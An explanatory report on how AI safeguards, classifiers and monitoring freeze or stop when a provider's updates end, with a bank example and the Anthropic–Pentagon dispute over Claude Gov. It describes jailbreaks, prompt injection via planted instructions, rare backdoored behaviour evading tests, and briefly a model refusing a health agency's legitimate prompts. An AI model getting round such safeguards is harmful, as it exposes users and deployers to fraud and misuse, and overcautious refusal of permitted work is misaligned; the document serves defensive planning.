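# Keeping AI systems safe when the model provider's updates stop

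## How safety updates reach a deployed AI model

The provider, which develops, supplies and updates a commercial AI model, usually shares the work of keeping it safe with the deployer, which uses the model in its own product or operations. Long after delivery, the provider's staff keep looking for ways people misuse the model and sending out defences against them. A cutoff is the end of those updates and that support, whether or not the model keeps running. After a cutoff, the model can still answer questions exactly as it did before, but the provider's staff no longer find and fix its weaknesses.

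A bank might have a customer assistant on its website that explains card charges, helps people report lost cards and answers questions about loans. The bank pays a provider for the underlying model, and most of what keeps the assistant from doing harm also comes from that provider.

### What the bank relies on

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Some of the protection is in the weights, because the provider trains the model to decline harmful requests, but that training is imperfect. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, but a universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests. It would let fraudsters use the bank's assistant as a general helper at the bank's expense.

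Providers therefore put further defences around the model. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Monitoring means reviewing how the model is used, at the time or afterwards, to detect misuse, faults or new attacks. It can catch patterns that aren't visible in any single message, such as one account making forty slightly different attempts in an evening. When the US company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring all traffic on the model to be retained for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests.

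A patch is any change made to close a known weakness, whether by retraining the model, updating a classifier or altering a rule. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model name stay fixed, so a retrained model is released under a new name and the bank has to switch to it. The classifiers and the routing of requests around the model can change while the name stays the same, so a classifier update can reach the bank's assistant without anyone at the bank doing anything or knowing about it.

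### Four ways to supply a model

Who can make such changes depends on how the bank gets its model.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can change the model | Who can change the classifiers | Who can review all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | Partner | Provider makes new versions, partner puts them into service | Partner operates them and may add its own | Partner |
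| Copy on the deployer's isolated machines | Deployer | Provider issues releases, deployer installs them | Provider issues releases, deployer installs them | Deployer |
| Open weights | Deployer, or a host it chooses | Anyone with a copy | Deployer | Deployer |

In all four the bank can also put checks of its own in front of the model and read its own logs.

A hosted model runs on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and the deployer reaches it over a network. The company that bills the deployer may not be the one that operates the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Claude both as a service Anthropic operates and as one AWS operates. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the service of that name and AWS handles login and billing, while AWS operates Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*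 states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the model on Bedrock.

When a partner runs a model on its own machines, it also takes over monitoring. For Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, according to the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access but does not receive the content, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS's documentation does not explain how Anthropic, which developed the model, would learn of an unfamiliar attack that AWS staff found.

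The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) compared nine providers and seven hosting companies and found that Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks. Hosting partners also set their own schedules for retiring models, as Anthropic warns customers in *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*. Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service in April 2026.

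A provider may supply a copy of its model to run on machines with no outside connection, for deployers that cannot let data leave their premises. Sambi (2026), a Google vice-president, announced in April that Google would bring its Gemini models to customers' own sites, including in a fully disconnected version. Someone has to carry updates in to disconnected machines. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require a customer that operates the system itself to install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice. The provider may have very little control after deployment. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a US appeals court that it cannot see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them.

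An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The provider may publish a better version later, but it cannot change the copy that the bank already holds. In the *gpt-oss model card* for its open-weight models, OpenAI says that after release it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access, and that some deployers will have to build extra safeguards to match the protection of its hosted service. OpenAI also publishes an open-weight classifier, covered in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, that checks content against whatever policy the deployer supplies. The bank could run that classifier on its own machines for as long as it liked, but it would have to write the policy and notice when the policy needed changing.

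### The life of a patch

If a security researcher discovers that certain prompts get the bank's assistant to coach a fraudster, the discovery does little good until it reaches someone who can act on it. For a hosted model, that mostly means the provider's staff. They learn about such problems from government testers, other companies, independent researchers and their own monitoring.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which researchers at Amazon got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. They got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's staff then had to reproduce the behaviour and decide how much it mattered. They gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model they tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic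 concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to its strongest models. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, since a US export-control order had led it to take Fable 5 offline, but comparing the model with others is the right test.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for such judgements. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort an attack needs and how easily others could obtain the technique. If the jailbreak gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools, reviewers stop scoring and treat the report as informational. A bank would struggle to do this alone because it would need other models for comparison, a copy of the classifier and people who know what attackers can already do without the assistant.

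The provider then retrains the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the steps for a different classifier. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted content from blocked content, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They developed new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier on it, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful material. The rewriting alone took several weeks.

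The new classifier also needs testing for false alarms, because it is easy to block more attacks by blocking more legitimate requests too. At the bank, a false alarm could block a customer who has just fallen for a scam, who is also the person most likely to describe one in detail. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak that gets only as far as this margin unlocks little of use to an attacker, but the margin also blocks some ordinary users' requests. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more innocent coding requests than its predecessor. The biology revision, by contrast, cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A deployer that loses its provider loses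 both the updates that block new attacks and the updates that reduce false alarms.

Releasing an update to a hosted model is quick, because the provider replaces the classifier on its own machines. In the Amazon case, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the export-control order. Some repairs are much faster. CAISI had earlier found two security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and used them to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which may explain the speed. Over the same summer, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen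 detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met roughly every week. Some reports led to product changes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further classifier training.

### Why a patch is rarely a complete repair

Engineers can often remove a software fault outright. The standard example is SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web page runs as a command to the database behind it. Engineers prevent this by writing database queries that keep commands and data separate, so the database never treats the visitor's text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nobody has an equivalent fix for language models. In prompt injection, a relative of the jailbreak, an attacker plants instructions in material that the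 model will read. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one part as command and another as data. Developers can train a model to favour the right instructions, or try to detect the wrong ones, but the underlying weakness remains. David C thinks it may never go away entirely, and advises designers to limit what the system can do.

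Jailbreaks are somewhat different because the attacker is usually the user, but Anthropic came to a similar view of them. Its launch announcement for Fable 5 called it "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", even though an outside bug bounty had found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Models have become harder to attack, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time in tests. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt would produce that result, so a defence that stops most single attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker.

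Anthropic and OpenAI both use classifiers to give people time to respond to attacks. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks take enough time and effort that its staff can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI reports that by the end of the British testing, finding a universal attack set off many warnings, which would normally get a real attacker banned. If no one is left to respond, an attacker can set off fifty warnings and keep trying.

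The contrast with software is limited, because an abandoned program also becomes less safe as researchers find new faults in it. But a properly fixed software vulnerability stays fixed, while retraining a classifier only makes a particular attack less likely to succeed, and attackers may still find variants that work.

### Losing the service and losing the updates

A cutoff can happen in three ways. A government can forbid a provider from supplying a model at all or to certain customers. An insolvent provider can become unable to pay the staff who make the updates, even if its computers keep running for a while. A contract dispute can end with one side suspending or terminating the agreement.

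Any of these may take away the service, the updates, or both. If the bank loses the service, its assistant returns errors, customers complain within minutes and managers start looking for a replacement. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a loss of this kind. If the bank loses only the updates, it is left with a frozen copy, meaning a model and safeguards that still run but are no longer updated. The assistant still explains card charges, and its classifier still blocks the attacks it learned to recognise before the cutoff, but nobody is retraining the classifier to block newer ones.

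How the bank gets the model largely determines whether it loses the model itself or only its updates. When a provider switches off a model that it hosts, the bank loses both. A copy on isolated machines can technically keep running, but the contract may forbid it. Google's terms for disconnected systems, for example, require the customer to stop using the software and delete every copy when the subscription ends. Open-weight models keep running, but they never had an update channel. The outcome is hardest to predict with partner hosting, because the partner may keep serving a model after the provider has stopped supporting it. The 143 days during which Bedrock still listed Claude 3 Haiku show that the partner's and provider's schedules can differ, but not whether anyone was still updating the model's safeguards.

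It is also hard for a deployer to tell when updates have stopped. Eight of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish release notes, but only two of them flag safety-relevant changes there. A bank that never saw its classifier updates arrive has no obvious way to notice when they stop. It also could not check from outside, because none of the nine offered a public way to confirm that the system answering a request, including its classifiers, was the one the provider had evaluated.

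## Listing which safeguards stop, freeze or remain

A deployer can list its safeguards in a dependency inventory before a cutoff to find out which ones depend on the provider's safety updates, even if it never sees those updates arrive. For every safeguard around the model, the inventory records who runs it, whose machines it runs on, and what will happen to it on the day the provider's support ends.

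### Making the inventory

The bank could start by following one customer's message from its website to the model and back, writing down everything that checks, blocks or records it. This will identify the classifiers and logs but miss safeguards that don't act on individual messages, such as the provider's warnings about new attacks. To find those, the bank's staff should also review their last few incidents and identify who told them about each problem and who helped fix it.

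Next to each safeguard, the staff write who runs it, where it runs and how they know. A contract clause or a page of the provider's documentation is reasonable evidence, but a test is better. If they believe a classifier runs entirely on the bank's server, they can disconnect the server from the internet and see whether the classifier still blocks anything.

On the day of the cutoff, each safeguard usually stops, freezes or remains. It *stops* if nobody does the job any more, *freezes* if it carries on exactly as it was after its last update, and *remains* if someone other than the provider runs it and can change it. A classifier on the bank's own server still counts as frozen if nobody at the bank can retrain it.

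The bank should work out which safeguards stop, freeze or remain in two cases, because it may lose the model or only the updates. If it loses the model, it also loses the safeguards in and around the model, but it will have little need for them until it switches to a fallback model, the one it uses when its usual model is unavailable or no longer safe. It will want its records of abusive users at that point, so it should keep its own copy. The table below covers the second case, in which the model keeps running without the provider's support. For a model on the provider's own machines, this would usually mean that the provider is insolvent but its computers are still on. The entries are what a deployer should expect by default, but its contract may well change some of them.

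| Safeguard | Hosted by the provider | Hosted by a cloud partner | Copy on the deployer's isolated machines | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Freeze | Freeze | Freeze | Freeze, as they did at download |
| Input and output classifiers | Freeze | Freeze, unless the partner can retrain them | Freeze, if they came with the model | Remain, if the deployer can retrain its own |
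| Account bans | Provider's bans freeze; deployer's own remain | Partner's and deployer's remain | Deployer's remain | Deployer's remain |
| Misuse review across customers | Stops | Remains among the partner's customers | Lessons from other customers stop arriving | None, unless a host does it |
| Warnings of new attacks | Stop | Provider's stop; partner's remain | Stop | Public warnings remain |
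| Help with incidents | Stops | Provider's stops; partner's remains | Stops | None, unless the deployer pays a host for it |
| Safety evaluations | Provider's stop; deployer's own remain | Provider's stop; partner's and deployer's remain | Provider's stop; deployer's own remain | Deployer's own remain |

Trained refusals freeze under every arrangement because they are in the weights. The safeguards that stop are mostly work that people do, and misuse review across customers is probably the hardest of these to replace. If a fraud ring tries the same trick on thirty companies that use one provider, the provider's staff can see thirty similar conversations, while the bank's staff see one odd conversation and reasonably ignore it. If the bank runs the model on isolated machines, the provider never saw its traffic, but the cutoff still ends the new releases that could include what the provider's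 staff learned from other customers.

Losing the provider's account bans matters less than it might seem, because the provider's customer is the bank. A ban would normally apply to the bank's account, not to a fraudster who uses the bank's website. Unless the bank gives the provider an identifier for each user, it has always had to ban abusive users itself, and it can continue to do so.

### Claude on classified military systems

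Deployers have little reason to publish their inventories. The US military's use of Claude is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued over it and both sides filed declarations about who can do what to a deployed model.

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. It gets these models through Anthropic's partners. This arrangement falls between two columns of the table because a partner supplies the platform, but the model runs in a secure government environment that Anthropic cannot access.

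According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has less protection. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also has no technical way to enforce the usage policy, so the policy is only a contract term.

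In April, Anthropic filed its account with the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that after deployment the company cannot "operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (A probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal activity.) The brief also says that there is no back door or remote kill switch, and that Anthropic cannot push changes the Pentagon has not approved. It calls the deployed model "static", meaning that the model does not degrade or change on its own.

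To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those from earlier models and people. Anthropic answers questions and responds to requests but does not supervise these tests. The Pentagon decides whether to put the new model into service.

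An inventory drawn up from these filings would look roughly like this:

| Safeguard | Who runs it | If Anthropic's support ends but the model stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Nobody; they are in the weights | Freeze |
| Monitor that scores prompts for risk | Runs alongside the model, out of Anthropic's reach | Freezes, unless someone in government can retrain it |
| Account bans and attack warnings | The court order does not cover them | Unknown |
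| Misuse review | The Pentagon or its partners, if anyone | Remains, if it exists |
| Incident help | Anthropic, at the Pentagon's request | Stops |
| Safety evaluations | The Pentagon and outside cloud companies | Remain, but no new Claude models arrive |
| Limits on use | Contract terms without technical enforcement | Depends on the contract |

On the day of a cutoff, the Pentagon would lose much less than the bank would. It already does its own testing, and Anthropic's staff were never watching its traffic. It would lose Anthropic's help and future models, including any repairs Anthropic had built into them.

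The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, needed that help in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Had this happened after a cutoff, the refusals would have continued.

### The Pentagon's case

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. This legal designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could expose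 its systems to sabotage.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract, set out the written case for the designation in a four-page memorandum of March 2. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also argued that because nobody can determine a model's intentions from its weights, the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or back doors. He warned of drift as well, in which Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic.

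The rest of the memorandum concerned trust. Michael argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on limits beyond those in the law. In a later declaration, Michael traced this to a meeting on December 4, 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Michael also objected to Anthropic's statements to the press, and to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

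Michael's declaration for the appeals court listed ways Anthropic could influence its models before and after delivery. Before delivery, Anthropic trains the model and so shapes what it will refuse. For the period after delivery, Michael cited, among other things, Anthropic engineers with security clearances.

Anthropic replied that such engineers get access only when the Pentagon grants it, and that they work under Pentagon supervision. It denied ever asking for a role in approving operations, and said it had offered contract language giving up any such role. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation in question. Anthropic also argued that all large language models are opaque, so opacity is no reason to single out Claude.

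The Pentagon narrowed its argument during the litigation. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They feared that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" of delivering it.

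The judge treated this as a sign that the original reasons were a pretext. The later argument is still much better, because a company that trains a model obviously can influence what it does, whereas there was no evidence that Anthropic could switch Claude off in mid-operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, made the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty whenever the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it. Even without sabotage, this applies to any supplier that might withhold its next model, or its help, because it dislikes how the customer is using the current one.

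### The removal order and the rulings

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Pentagon units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates the order to March 5, and Anthropic's brief dates it to March 6. Hegseth had already said that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump had told the company to "be helpful during this phase out period" or face civil and criminal consequences. During the negotiations, Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

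Civilian agencies moved much faster. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. On March 2, after the cutoff had begun, the Department of Health and Human Services asked its staff to start an inventory, telling them to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

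Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and denied it a fair chance to respond, and that the legal definition of a supply-chain risk had not been met. It found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by ordinary means.

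The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, but asked both sides to explain how Claude operates after the Pentagon deploys it. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on the model's opacity. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted. Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

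On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that the continued integration of Claude into its systems was a national-security risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) on the news site Bot Mutiny. Katsas also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

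The two rulings concern different laws, so the California decision does not lift the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California ruling. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

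### Why a static model can become less safe

Anthropic called the deployed model static to rebut a charge of sabotage. The description supports that rebuttal, because Anthropic cannot secretly change the weights if every change needs the Pentagon's approval. It is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, though a deployer filling in an inventory might easily take it as reassurance.

Suppose the bank's assistant can only answer questions, and a known jailbreak makes it ignore its instructions and give an embarrassing answer. The bank then connects the assistant to its payments system so that customers can move money by asking. The same jailbreak may now cost someone their savings, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

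A frozen copy also can't adapt as attackers learn, and the next section estimates how soon this matters. A classified network has fewer potential attackers than a public website because its users have security clearances. But the Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, which means reading material that adversaries wrote. An adversary could plant instructions in that material without having an account on the network. If the adversary discovers a new way to word such instructions, it can use it against a model whose weights haven't been updated.

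Test results go out of date when a model is put to new uses, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of task it expects to use it for. If analysts later use it for something else, the old results provide very little evidence of how it will behave.

This is also why Michael's point about drift deserves more consideration than it got. It was wrong as a description of the weights, and Anthropic was right that it reflected a misunderstanding of how a deployed model works. But engineers also use "drift" for a change in the material a fixed model has to handle. The bank's assistant will have this problem as soon as the bank changes its card fees, unless somebody gives it the new ones.

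A static model has advantages. It won't start refusing legitimate requests overnight because of an update that nobody at the bank asked for, and last month's test still applies because the weights haven't changed. These are good reasons to want control over when a model changes, but they don't justify writing "remains" in the inventory where "freezes" is correct.

### Update access as protection and exposure

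Closing a jailbreak requires changing how the model or its classifiers respond. Anyone with the access to do that can also make changes the deployer would not want. The provider might do so by accident, as when a new classifier blocks innocent customers, or, in principle, deliberately.

In its court defence, Anthropic showed that it couldn't interfere with a deployed copy of Claude because it had no access to the copy, couldn't see the prompts and couldn't run the classifiers. For the same reasons, Anthropic cannot notice or stop an attack on that copy. In protecting itself from its supplier, the Pentagon gave up protection that the supplier could have provided.

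The government still worried about the delivery of new models, the one channel that remained open. The California court answered that many suppliers of defence software could hide something in an update, that the Pentagon tests every model before using it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic was uniquely dangerous, but it is less reassuring about model updates in general. Reviewers of conventional software can at least read the code, whereas testers of a model can only find behaviour that their prompts bring out. If a model misbehaved on one prompt in 100,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would have about a 1% chance of catching it, and someone who planted the behaviour deliberately could make it rarer still.

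The Pentagon had a point about updates, but it applies to every AI supplier. It counts against Anthropic in particular only if there is some specific reason to distrust Anthropic, and the judges disagreed in large part about whether a public quarrel over contract terms is such a reason. If the Pentagon switched suppliers, it would still depend on another company's updates and opaque model.

A deployer can decide how much access to grant the provider and record the trade-off in the inventory. If the provider can change the classifiers at any time, the bank gets new defences within hours, along with any mistakes in them. If the bank has to approve each change, it can test for mistakes first, but until testing is finished it stays open to attacks the provider already knows how to block. Refusing all updates removes this route for interference but leaves the bank with a frozen copy. Most deployers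 are far more likely to face an ordinary attacker than a treacherous provider, so they have reason to take classifier updates quickly and keep the slow approval process for new models. The military has more reason than a bank to worry about its supplier, and can better afford a testing team.

The inventory should also record the leverage a provider has without access to the system. The provider can refuse to supply the next model or to provide support. Contracts can soften the effect with notice and wind-down periods, during which supply or support continues for a fixed time.

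### Errors that are easy to make

The simplest mistake is to copy the list of safeguards from the provider's public documentation without checking which version of the product the deployer has. Someone who did this for Claude Gov would list real-time intervention, which Claude Gov lacks. The disease-control agency had the reverse problem because its system for public-health experts had safeguards meant for the general public.

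People can also easily mistake a monitor for a safeguard that blocks misuse by itself. Claude Gov's risk scores protect people only if a person or program reads them and acts, so the inventory should name that person or program. If the bank's entry for misuse review is just "logs retained", the bank should add who reads the logs and how often.

Some safeguards exist only as contract terms. No software enforced Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, one of the two restrictions that the Pentagon fought to remove. The inventory should list such terms in a separate row from technical safeguards and note whether they still apply after the contract ends.

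Many inventories will also be too short because they cover only the models that the deployer buys directly. The removal order applied to the Pentagon's contractors as well as its own offices, and trade associations told the California court about members who had no clear guidance on what to do when Anthropic's tools had helped produce something they sold. The bank may depend on a provider it has no contract with, through the company that screens its loan applications. It has to ask its suppliers which models they use, and ask again when their contracts renew, because suppliers switch models. One of Anthropic's partners moved to a competitor's model so that it could keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

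Deployers tend to put this work off. Health and Human Services was already preparing to disable Claude when it asked its staff about dependencies, three days after the president's order. The department could still find out what it was about to lose, but it had no time to test whether a replacement would work.

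## Estimating how fast frozen safeguards weaken

A frozen copy's weights and classifiers stay the same, but it becomes less safe as attackers learn, the deployer connects it to new systems and users' requests change. How quickly this happens is an open question, and a literature search found no study that followed a real deployment after its updates stopped. Researchers have studied this indirectly, for example by replaying months of attacks against an old classifier or by timing experts as they tried to bypass safeguards. Their results suggest that attackers could find a working bypass for a frozen copy on a public website within months, perhaps weeks.

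### Why a frozen copy gets easier to attack

People keep finding jailbreaks and sharing them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where anyone could upload a jailbreak in 2023 and users voted on which ones worked. A visitor could copy the most popular one, add a harmful request and use it without understanding it. A provider's staff can also read such a site and patch the model, which usually makes a published jailbreak much less useful. Nobody patches a frozen copy, so the number of known jailbreaks that work on it can only go up.

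Attackers don't have to study the bank's assistant to benefit from this. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which some jailbreaks that people invented for one model worked well on others. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes this to similarities in how models represent text internally. A new attack won't always work on an older model, though. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 models and found that smaller models sometimes resisted better because they couldn't follow complicated instructions. Overall, however, newer models were harder to jailbreak, especially within the same family, and a frozen copy doesn't gain that added resistance.

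Stronger AI also helps attackers. Panfilov and colleagues had language models try to jailbreak each other in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attacking models' tendency to refuse, then gave each up to 25 attempts at every harmful request. The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, the success rate was high when the attacker was at least as capable as the target and dropped quickly once the target was more capable.

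A frozen copy's capability stays the same, so attackers gain on it with each new model release. The strongest attacker model in the study scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro, and anyone can now download much better models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A frozen copy of a leading closed model could therefore stay ahead of the open models available to attackers for roughly that long.

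AISI's own data casts doubt on part of this. In a public attack competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attacks. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them, and for a frozen copy that work has stopped. Meanwhile, attackers' tools have kept improving. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

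The deployer can also weaken the safeguards. If the bank fine-tunes its copy, training it further on the bank's own records, it may undo part of the provider's safety training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that fine-tuning quickly erodes safeguards even when the people doing it mean no harm. Giving the model new tools, such as access to the bank's payments system, increases the damage a jailbreak can do, but published measurements of that effect are hard to find.

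Customers also change what they ask for, and a classifier has no examples of scams that appeared after it was trained. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor, and gives the example of a bank noticing that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling. The wording of such requests doesn't look like an attack, so a system that searches for suspicious phrasing will miss them.

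### Old classifiers and newer attacks

Piet and colleagues came closest to directly measuring how fast frozen safeguards weaken. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023, partly by sampling archived copies of JailbreakChat in proportion to votes. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it afterward. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

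The increase matters most against a persistent attacker. Suppose someone tried 20 different jailbreaks, each with the average chance of getting past the detector, and the results were independent. The chance that at least one succeeded would have been about 4% at the start and 68% after nine months.

Piet and colleagues also retrained a detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting where it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. The method works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. Most of the weakening in 2023 was apparently gradual enough for routine retraining to prevent.

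These numbers may not carry over well to a deployment today. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and didn't adapt to it, which probably makes the results too optimistic. On the other hand, their detector was trained on only a month of data, and a commercial classifier starts with much more.

Ming and colleagues report more alarming figures for a deployed classifier. Sangfor released a version on March 30, 2026, and over about two months its staff identified 15 new threats that called for an update. Ming and colleagues studied six of these: three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content. They tested the March version against each threat on real traffic. Its F1 scores, which combine missed threats and false alarms into one figure out of 100, ranged from 22 to 84. After the update aimed at each threat, the scores ranged from 97 to 99.

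The March version missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones. It caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, which the update raised to 99%. It caught 97% of attacks that used one of the jailbreak techniques, but it also blocked 67% of harmless requests written in a similar style. The update cut those false alarms to 2%. If the bank had frozen the March version, it might have noticed the false alarms first, because customers complain about them.

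Sangfor has an interest in showing that its updates matter, and Ming and colleagues picked threats that had got through, so these scores don't describe the classifier's average performance. Its scores on general safety tests changed little over the six updates. An update for one threat gave little protection against another, which is a more useful result for someone with a frozen copy. Five updates for other threats raised the classifier's score on the sixth threat only from 58 to 69, and the update for that threat then raised it to 97.

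Other researchers have tested classifiers on attacks that were unfamiliar to them, though not necessarily newer than the classifiers. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a version of Meta's LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plainly harmful requests. When researchers disguised the same requests with three kinds of jailbreak, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

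The new prompts may have been harder. A steep drop also isn't inevitable, since one of Young's ten classifiers lost only 6.5 percentage points. But Young suspects that some classifiers had been trained on the public prompts. If so, a good score on a public test at the cutoff would be weak evidence of how well the bank's classifier will handle next year's attacks.

### How much updates and better classifiers help

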